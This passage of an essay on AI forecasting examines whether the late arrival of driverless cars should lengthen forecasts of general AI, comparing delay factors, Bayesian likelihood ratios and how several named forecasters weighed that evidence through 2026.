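The weak point of this method is that it ignores a lot of evidence. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much work went into AI each year and that general AI hasn't arrived. That person wouldn't know about driverless cars or the AI-written proofs of November 2026. In 2021, Davidson thought that leaving out such evidence made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near general AI. Given the systems of 2026, leaving it out could easily make them too low.

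### Stretching the forecast

A simpler method is to divide the time something took by the time people expected it to take. Many of the promises of 2015 and 2016 allowed about five years, and driverless service took about ten years to reach ten metropolitan areas, so the delay factor is two. For example, someone who expects general AI in five years, at the end of 2031, would instead expect it in ten, at the end of 2036.

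Doubling the expected wait also has a large effect on probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, with the same chance each year if it hasn't already arrived. Doubling the median to ten years cuts the chance within five years to 1 − 2^(−1/2), or 29%. Doubling adds only a year or two for someone who expects general AI in a year or two, but it moves a forecast of 2046 to 2066.

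The factor also depends on which promise one picks.

| Forecast | Years allowed | Years taken | Delay factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brin, 2012: people can experience driverless cars | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Christiano, 2016: service in ten US cities | 7.5 | About 10.5 | 1.4 |
| Baidu, 2016: autonomous vehicles in ten Chinese cities | 3 | At most 9 | At most 3 |
| Ford, 2016: Level 4 robotaxi in high volume | 5 | More than 10 | More than 2 |
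| Musk, 2017: private car in which the owner can sleep | 2 | More than 9 | More than 4.5 |

A worse problem is that people discuss driverless cars because they were late. Anyone who takes a delay factor from a famous delay will get a number above one. A forecast about mathematics gives a much lower number. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. The researchers had expected this to take 29 years, and it took less than two, which gives a factor of about 0.06.

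Applying that factor to the same five-year forecast would put general AI less than four months away. Nobody should believe this, but the reasoning is the same as for doubling the forecast, with the factor taken from a different field.

Todd made a similar mistake himself. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. He found that over 18 months, AI researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) mostly underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. What the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months, a delay factor of between one and three.

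The right factor depends on who made the forecast. Most of the missed dates for cars came from executives, so a factor above one is a sensible correction for an AI company's announcements. Applying it to a survey of researchers would probably make the forecast worse, because researchers have recently expected slower progress than occurred.

Forecasts of general-purpose AI are a closer comparison for this question than forecasts about cars. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes very fast progress toward AI that surpasses people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. These figures imply a delay factor of 1.3 to 1.5, which would turn a five-year forecast into about seven years. But they measure progress over only part of the way to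 general AI, and Google's driverless cars also made good early progress before arriving late.

### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to take account of the delay in driverless cars without assuming that general AI will be late by the same proportion. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

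Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, which is odds of 1:1. If a delay like the one in driving is half as likely if general AI will arrive by then as if it won't, the likelihood ratio is 1:2. That makes the new odds 1:2 and lowers the probability to 33%. A ratio of 1:1.2 would lower it only to 45%. Doubling a five-year median, which lowered the probability from 50% to 29%, has the same effect as a ratio of about 1:2.4, so people who apply a delay factor are treating driving as stronger evidence than they may realize.

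To choose a ratio, a forecaster can imagine 100 possible futures from 2016 in which general AI arrives by 2036 and 100 in which it doesn't. The forecaster then estimates how many in each group have no driverless service in ten US cities by July 2023.

| Likelihood ratio | Taxis late, out of 100 futures with general AI by 2036 | Taxis late, out of 100 futures without it | Forecast falls from 50% to |
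| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1.2 | 59 | 71 | 45% |
| 1:2 | 43 | 87 | 33% |

In both rows the taxis are late in 65% of the futures, which fits Christiano's estimate in hindsight that success had been 30% to 40% likely. But in the second row, they arrive on time in 57 of the futures with early general AI and only 13 of the others, more than four times as often. That would make sense if the same breakthroughs determined when both arrived. The link is too strong if general AI means AI that does most intellectual work, because such an AI doesn't need to drive, so a ratio near 1:1.2 is more reasonable. If the definition includes nearly all physical work, 1:2 is easier to defend.

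These numbers are guesses about futures nobody can observe, which is the method's weak point. A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who in 2026 put the chance at 50% has known about the delay for years and has probably already allowed for it. The adjustment makes sense only for a forecast made without considering driverless cars.

### Why ten failures may be worth little more than one

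The 27 overoptimistic predictions in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list are not 27 independent pieces of evidence, because they were all about one technology. Whatever delayed Ford's robotaxi probably delayed BMW's cars too.

The same applies, less obviously, to different fields that use the same method. Suppose household robots and automated surgery are also late, and that each of the three delays alone would have a ratio of 1:1.5. Multiplying the ratios gives 1:3.4, which lowers a 50% forecast to 23%. But if all three are late because deep learning needs a huge number of examples, a forecaster who knows about driving should already expect the other two delays. Those two might then have ratios of only 1:1.1 each, which would make the combined ratio 1:1.8 and lower the forecast to about 36%.

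Optimists have to be just as careful, because AI's successes in translation, programming and mathematics all draw on large language models and so aren't three independent signs that general AI is close. Driving is useful evidence because it tests deep learning on a task quite unlike processing text, though Waymo now uses language models too.

### What forecasters did with the delay

In July 2023, Christiano wrote that, in hindsight, his old 60% forecast for driverless taxis should have been 30% to 40%. He also gave about a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert. He wrote that the experience with cars had made him more cautious about AI, but not enough to go below 30%. He had spent 10 to 20 hours studying driverless cars and thousands on AI. Unlike the people he had asked about cars, the AI researchers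 he most respected thought his AI forecast was too low.

By November 2026, Christiano thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down, as he told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026). By superintelligence he meant AI much better than people at almost everything. His earlier 30%, spread evenly over ten years, would be about 3.5% a year. Going from 3.5% to 33% requires a likelihood ratio of about 14:1, and the new forecast is for a more demanding event. Newer evidence about AI itself thus moved him far more than the evidence from driverless cars could at any reasonable likelihood ratio.

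Much of that evidence concerns how fast AI is speeding up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call this the biggest reason for their new forecast, a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes in forecasts but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

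Patel also changed his mind that autumn. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He mainly cites AI's rapid progress in mathematics and its growing role in AI research, which he thinks suits AI for similar reasons. Neither concerns driving. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he had long argued that models were less productive because they learned poorly. This is close to LeCun's complaint about driving systems, but Patel no longer thinks poor learning rules out superintelligence by 2030.

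Erdil is more cautious. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040 (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). He gave about a 20% chance that a rapid burst of AI-driven progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave more than 50%. Erdil said they differed mainly on whether AI could keep making AI research much faster without more computing power or real-world data. That disagreement isn't about driving, although Erdil's earlier use of Moravec's paradox suggests he would expect slow progress in physical work.

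Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, in an entry to a contest whose judges put it at roughly 10% to 45%. Driving explains almost none of that gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the driving case halved their odds of the necessary algorithms being found (a ratio of 1:2), lowering the probability from 75% to 60%. Without it, their final estimate would have been 0.5%.

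The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives driving much more weight. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he says that writing about self-driving cars and sidewalk robots left him with a strong intuition that "these things always take longer than you think". His median forecast for AI that could sustain itself without people is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20. Ajeya Cotra, who discusses the question with him, thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years.

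| Forecaster | What they forecast | Probability or date | Part that driving plays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano, July 2023 | AI as useful as cheap simulations of any expert | 30% by July 2033 | A small reason for caution |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less | 0.4% by 2043 | Part of one factor in ten |
| Lee | AI that doesn't need people | Under 10% within 20 years | A main reason |
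| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not among his main reasons |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Not part of his dispute with Kokotajlo |

Driving is also more relevant to Lee's forecast than to the others. An AI that could sustain itself without people would have to run mines, factories and power stations, where it would face many of the same difficulties as a driverless car.

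These forecasts are each about a different event, so they can't be ranked by optimism alone. In an expert survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labor was 2116. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, whereas doubling a five-year forecast adds only five.
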